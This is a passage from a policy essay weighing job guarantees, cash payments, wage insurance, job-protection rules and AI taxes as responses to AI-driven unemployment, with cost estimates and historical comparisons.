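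The gap in support does not prove that people would rather work for their money. The guaranteed income would have abolished other benefits, while the jobs came on top of them. Someone already drawing €1,000 in benefits would have gained little from a guaranteed income of €1,000, except that they could keep it after finding work. Lehner acknowledges that the survey compared whole packages of policies. Respondents did not choose between €1,500 with a job and €1,500 without one.

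When asked about a job that paid about as much as unemployment benefits, 59% of respondents said they would turn it down and a third said they would take it. The share who would take it doubled when the job paid an extra €500 a month. Some of those who refused the first offer may have objected to pay below any legal minimum, but most evidently did not want the latent benefits enough to work for almost no extra money.

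People who had been unemployed for longer were less willing to take a guaranteed job, even though the policy is meant for them. They may have grown used to not working, or they may have stayed unemployed because they were already less willing or able to take a job. In the Austrian pilot, by contrast, everyone who received an offer accepted it, perhaps because staff had matched the jobs to the people.

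## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Fear of AI has brought most of these policies back into American politics. Many proposals would give displaced workers either a job or money, and a few existing rules are meant to stop employers from eliminating jobs in the first place.

### Proposals for jobs

Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) sets out the broadest plan, a House resolution calling for every adult to have an enforceable legal right to a public job. The federal government would fund the jobs, and local communities would run them. The work would include caring for children and old people, building transit systems and protecting the environment. It would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The resolution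 only declares what the government should do, so passing it would not create any jobs.

Other plans are narrower. Brown (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* that Senator Chris Van Hollen has a bill to fund temporary jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies that would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which shares its initials with the New Deal's WPA. It would give grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme could grow when more people needed work.

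Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes the fullest argument for providing jobs rather than cash. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he says the goal should be "economic dignity", which includes being able to support a family, pursue one's potential and work without humiliation. He wants AI revenue to fund "double dignity jobs", decent jobs that help other people live decently. The United States has only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for the 8 to 16 million people with conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy, and 8 million students attend schools without a counsellor.

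### Proposals for money

Some economists and commentators think the ordinary welfare state can meet most of the need. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, doubts that AI calls for new kinds of policy. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends repairing unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and helps people however they lost their jobs. A government that targeted aid at particular occupations could easily pick the wrong ones. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training radiologists, and a government that had acted on this prediction to support radiologists would have spent money on a profession that went on to thrive.

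Several proposals would extend this insurance. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would add federal wage insurance. Robert Litan proposes another form of insurance against AI disruption in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). In 2001, he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance in response to foreign trade.

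Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", in which machines produce so much that everyone can live well and work only if they want to. This is more a forecast than a policy, because he has not specified a payment level or a tax to fund it.

The economist Ioana Marinescu thinks the right policy depends on how long the job losses last. Her *Resilient by Design* (2025) recommends insurance and help with finding work if AI raises unemployment only briefly, and an income guarantee if jobs become permanently scarce. The usual worry that cash discourages work matters less in the second case, since few jobs would be available.

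Among critics on the right, Solon and Gramm argue that past aid for workers between jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. Their claim is too sweeping, because the American wage insurance scheme appears to have paid for itself. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* warns that a welfare state funded by AI would create the underclass it was supposed to prevent. The cash trials found much smaller effects on work than this warning implies, but none supported people who expected never to work again.

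Voters seem to prefer jobs to income support, but the poll that Bruenig cites did not compare the two at the same income. In that poll, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% wanted "direct income support". The first option specified good pay, while the second specified no amount. The Austrian survey had the same limitation.

### Rules that preserve jobs against AI

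California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters campaigned for them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Licensing laws can similarly protect office and professional jobs. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI, so a licensed person has to provide it. Lawmakers justified these measures mainly on safety grounds, as they did requirements for a second person in the train cab, and it will be just as hard to establish how much safety each job adds.

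China protects workers through its law on dismissals. An employer can dismiss someone, with severance pay, if a major change in circumstances makes the employment contract impossible to carry out. Some firms have argued that adopting AI is such a change. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicized the case of a map-data worker named Liu, whose employer had automated the work and dismissed Liu after about 15 years. The arbitrators ruled against the firm because it had chosen to adopt AI, so the change was not beyond its control. A Hangzhou court later ruled similarly for a worker who had refused a transfer to a much lower-paid post.

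These decisions make dismissal more expensive but do not prevent it. Chinese severance is normally a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. After 15 years, a worker could get 30 months' pay instead of 15, although limits apply to high earners. If AI saved the firm 90% of the worker's pay, the firm would recover the 30 months' pay in less than three years. Chinese law also allows large-scale layoffs after a major technological change, provided the firm first tries to change people's contracts, consults its staff and reports to the authorities. The rulings work rather like the compulsory buyouts of younger American firemen, except that employers pay more.

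### What the proposals would cost

At $25 an hour, a full-time year of 2,080 hours pays $52,000. A million guaranteed jobs would therefore cost $52 billion in wages, the same as giving those people that money without the jobs. The table leaves out overhead, the value of the work and any taxes the government gets back. The exception is Sperling's $75,000, which is the full cost of each job.

| Policy | People | Each, per year | Total per year |
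|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed jobs or equal cash for a million people | 1 million | $52,000 | $52 billion |
| The same for everyone unemployed in November 2026 | 6.9 million | $52,000 | $359 billion |
| Sperling's service jobs | 20 million | $75,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| $1,000 a month for every US adult | 267 million | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion |
| $52,000 for every US adult | 267 million | $52,000 | $13.9 trillion |

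A policy's cost depends far more on whom it covers than on whether it requires work. If supervision and materials added a quarter to the wage bill, a million jobs would cost $65 billion instead of $52 billion, and the value of the work might cover the difference. Extending a payment from the unemployed to all adults would multiply its cost by 39. The last row shows one possible version of a universal high income, which would cost more than 40% of current GDP.

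Sperling uses the same reasoning to argue that 20 million jobs, plus payments to working families and help for displaced workers, would cost about $1 trillion less than UBI. But this comparison uses UBI's gross cost. If taxes took the full payment back from the better-off half of adults, UBI's net cost would be about $1.6 trillion, not much more than the cost of the jobs alone.

Requiring work also affects who signs up. If a government offered $52,000 in cash to anyone without a job, many people would soon quit theirs. A work requirement discourages this, but at $25 an hour it would discourage only people who could earn about as much elsewhere. Nearly 40 million Americans earn less than $17 an hour, according to Senator Cory Booker, quoted in NJFAC's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*. If a quarter of them moved to guaranteed jobs, their wages would cost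 $520 billion a year, more than it would cost to pay everyone now unemployed the same wage.

Private employers would raise pay to keep many of these workers, as they did in Andhra Pradesh and Addis Ababa. Pressley wants this, but it makes the small, low-paid Austrian pilot a poor guide to what a $25 guarantee would do. The Gulf states may be a better guide, since their governments also paid citizens much more than many private employers would.

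### The speed and scale of job losses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In today's American labour force, that would be about 17 to 34 million unemployed people. At its peak the WPA employed roughly 6% of American workers, equivalent to about 10 million people today. So there is a precedent for creating as many jobs as would be needed at the bottom of Amodei's range, but not at the top.

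Job losses from AI are much smaller so far. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from a network that promotes basic income, reports that American employers blamed AI for 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts they announced in May 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the AI cuts were about 2% of that. Some firms may also have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

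Attrition works only if jobs disappear slowly. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If AI removed half the jobs in an occupation over five years, 10% of the original jobs would disappear each year, and retirements would offset only a quarter of that loss. Some people would leave for other reasons, but fewer than usual if other employers were not hiring.

The railway and dock settlements affected tens of thousands of people while other industries were growing, so they are weak evidence about a fast, broad wave of job losses. In such a wave, the findings from Shchekino and China would matter more, because in both places it was much easier to release workers when growing firms nearby could hire them. Wage insurance also depends on employers having vacancies, and short-time work depends on demand returning.

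The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains will create enough new work for people. Given that uncertainty, it recommends better data and pilots of wage insurance and training. That seems sensible for the next few years, but a wage insurance pilot in 2027 could not show how the policy would perform at 15% unemployment.

### People who never get hired

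Most research on job loss follows people who already had jobs. When American telephone companies automated their switchboards, the operators suffered but later generations of young women found other work, according to research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross described in The Argument. The payroll data for 2026 suggest nearly the opposite pattern for AI, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and young people having trouble getting hired.

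That weakens the case for job protection, which does nothing for people without a job and gives firms a reason to be careful about hiring. If a firm expects AI to make a new recruit unnecessary in three years, the prospect of paying compensation is another reason not to hire.

Unemployment insurance has a similar gap. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that benefits depend on past wages and are for people who lost work involuntarily. A graduate who has never had a job generally gets nothing, even if Congress extends the benefits. One bill might reach such people. A supporter quoted in Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) says it would use money from the AI industry to fund "paid work that carries a credential".

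Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have, and that the gap disappeared within about ten years. Many caught up by moving to better employers once those employers started hiring again. Graduates shut out by AI could not catch up this way if the better employers never resumed hiring.

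The Civilian Conservation Corps is the closest precedent for giving young people a first job, but it enrolled poor and often underfed men during the Depression. Nobody has tested whether a public job would help a healthy accounting graduate, who may mainly need the experience that a junior accounting job used to provide.

### Office workers

The historical evidence is mostly about miners, dockers, factory workers, labourers and the long-term unemployed. Many of the people most exposed to AI have better-paid office jobs, so the same policies would replace a smaller share of their income. A displaced analyst who earned $120,000 a year would make less than half that in a guaranteed job at $25 an hour.

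The American wage insurance scheme would have done even less. If the analyst found a new job at $70,000, the loss would be $100,000 over two years. The scheme paid at most $10,000, and in its later years it excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. A version for office workers would need higher limits, so it would cost more per person and might not pay for itself, as the old scheme was found to do.

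American office workers also have little bargaining power to demand a buyout. Firemen and West Coast dockers could demand payment because their union contracts let them block the new methods. Few American professionals outside government belong to a union, and most employers can dismiss them at will. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes to try to rebuild some of that power by having unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would bring them into contact with workers they do not now represent.

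Losing a job in the United States can also mean losing affordable health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed, and suggests letting workers choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits. Cash may therefore do less for displaced Americans than it did in the German trial, where recipients had public health insurance throughout. Family premiums could use up a monthly payment of $1,000.

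It is uncertain whether office workers would miss the latent benefits of work more than miners did. They may have more savings and more interests outside work, but they may also get more of their status from their occupation. In the Austrian survey, opponents of both policies tended to have had more prestigious work, which suggests that some displaced professionals would turn down a guaranteed job cutting grass, though they might accept one advising students.

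### Machines that keep getting cheaper

Diesel locomotives made one crew member, the fireman, unnecessary, and the number of surplus workers then stayed roughly the same for decades. AI could make more kinds of work unnecessary each year. Unions and employers would then have to bargain repeatedly, and an agreement that looked generous when signed could soon cover far more surplus jobs than expected, as the firemen's agreement of 1937 did.

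Cheaper machines also make some preserved jobs costly in the way the rules at the iron ore mines were. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they take ten hours off. If that limit applied to the operator of a self-driving truck, the truck would have to stop after 11 hours or carry two people. With one operator, a truck that could otherwise run for 20 hours a day would run for 11. Its customers would pay the operator's wage and lose 45% of the truck's working time.

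The same problem could arise in offices. Suppose AI can draft 500 insurance decisions an hour, and a law requires a person to spend six minutes checking each one. Keeping up would take 50 people, and with fewer, customers would have to wait. The checks might be worth the wages and delays if they caught serious mistakes. If they did not, it would be better to pay the 50 people anyway and send the decisions out without the checks. The mines' experience is probably more relevant to AI than the fireman's, because a fast machine loses more output each time it has to wait for someone.

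New firms would make such rules harder to maintain. The Carnegie Endowment notes pessimists' concern that competition from businesses built around AI could speed up layoffs elsewhere. These businesses would have no surplus staff to protect, just as Felixstowe had no registered dockers. A law that covered a whole industry could stop new domestic firms from undercutting older ones, but foreign competitors might still do so. American unions would find it easier to preserve jobs in trucking than in software, because customers can buy software from anywhere.

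### Whether public jobs would stay useful

Sperling expects jobs in teaching, counselling and care to survive because people want help from other people, and because AI can make workers better at these jobs. Teachers could spend less time on grading and more on individual students. The evidence for this is mostly forecasts by economists and technology executives, some of whom sell AI. But someone with dementia would plausibly want a person's company even if a machine could remind them to take their pills.

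Other public jobs look less secure. The WPA paid writers to produce guidebooks, and one participant in the Austrian pilot documented a town's history. AI can now do much of this work. Suppose a public job pays $40,000, needs $8,000 in supervision and equipment, and produces work worth $15,000, for a net cost of $33,000. If AI could do the same work for $1,000, employing a person would save only that $1,000, and the net cost would rise to $47,000. Giving the person $40,000 in cash would be $7,000 cheaper, so the job would have to be worth at least $7,000 to the person who held it, apart from the pay.

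Guaranteed work might be satisfying for some people, as it was for many of the refugees in Bangladesh. But the refugees had reason to think their work was useful, and none of the job trials studied people who knew that a cheap machine could do the same work. The Lego experiment and the surveys on useless jobs suggest that this knowledge would make the work less satisfying. The case for guaranteed jobs is therefore stronger for care than for paperwork, and it gets weaker if AI and robots become good at both.

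Expanding care work also has practical limits. Sperling's 20 million jobs would nearly double the number of Americans who work in health care and social assistance. About 40% of support workers for people with disabilities leave each year, largely because the pay is poor. Higher wages would keep more of them, but someone who takes the job only because AI has eliminated every alternative may not be good at it.

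### Paying for it when wages shrink

Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $80,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The American government loses about $21,000 a year in income and payroll tax. The firm saves about $66,000, counting its own share of payroll tax. If all of that becomes profit, the government recovers about $14,000 through the 21% corporate tax. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices instead, customers gain but the government recovers much less.

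This makes preserving jobs even more tempting to a government short of money. It also makes the cash trials a weaker guide to national policy, because a government could not simply raise wage taxes to pay for a basic income if fewer people were earning wages.

Whether the government would have the money depends on how much AI adds to output. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%, so the government collects 24. If output doubles and wages fall by half, to 30, it collects 34.5 at the same tax rates. If wages fall by half but output rises by only 10%, it collects 21, with many more people to support. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic considers scenarios as extreme as the one in which output doubles, and thinks the main difficulty would be sharing the gains rather than producing them.

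Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, conclude that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. They would tax AI services sold to consumers differently from AI that firms use as productive capital. Taxing AI used as capital raises the cost of everything it helps to make and discourages investment.

While unemployment is 5% or less, Casar's bill would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of text that models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Bill Gates also wants a tax on tokens and robots, because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". These proposals resemble the tax on automated jobs that follows from the AI Layoff Trap model, though a token tax would also fall on uses of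 AI that don't replace anyone.

A 3% tax would cover the wages for a million jobs at $25 an hour only if the companies had about $1.7 trillion a year in taxable revenue. Higher rates during a slump would raise more, but large job guarantees would still need money from other taxes.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. If the public's stake were worth $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each adult would get about $150, a tenth of Alaska's 2019 dividend. The payment could become substantial if the companies became many times more valuable, which is also when people would be most likely to need it.

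The Gulf monarchies have supported their citizens for decades with oil revenue rather than taxes on wages, but the oil was inside their borders. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own, so they would depend on taxing local purchases of AI services and on other domestic taxes.
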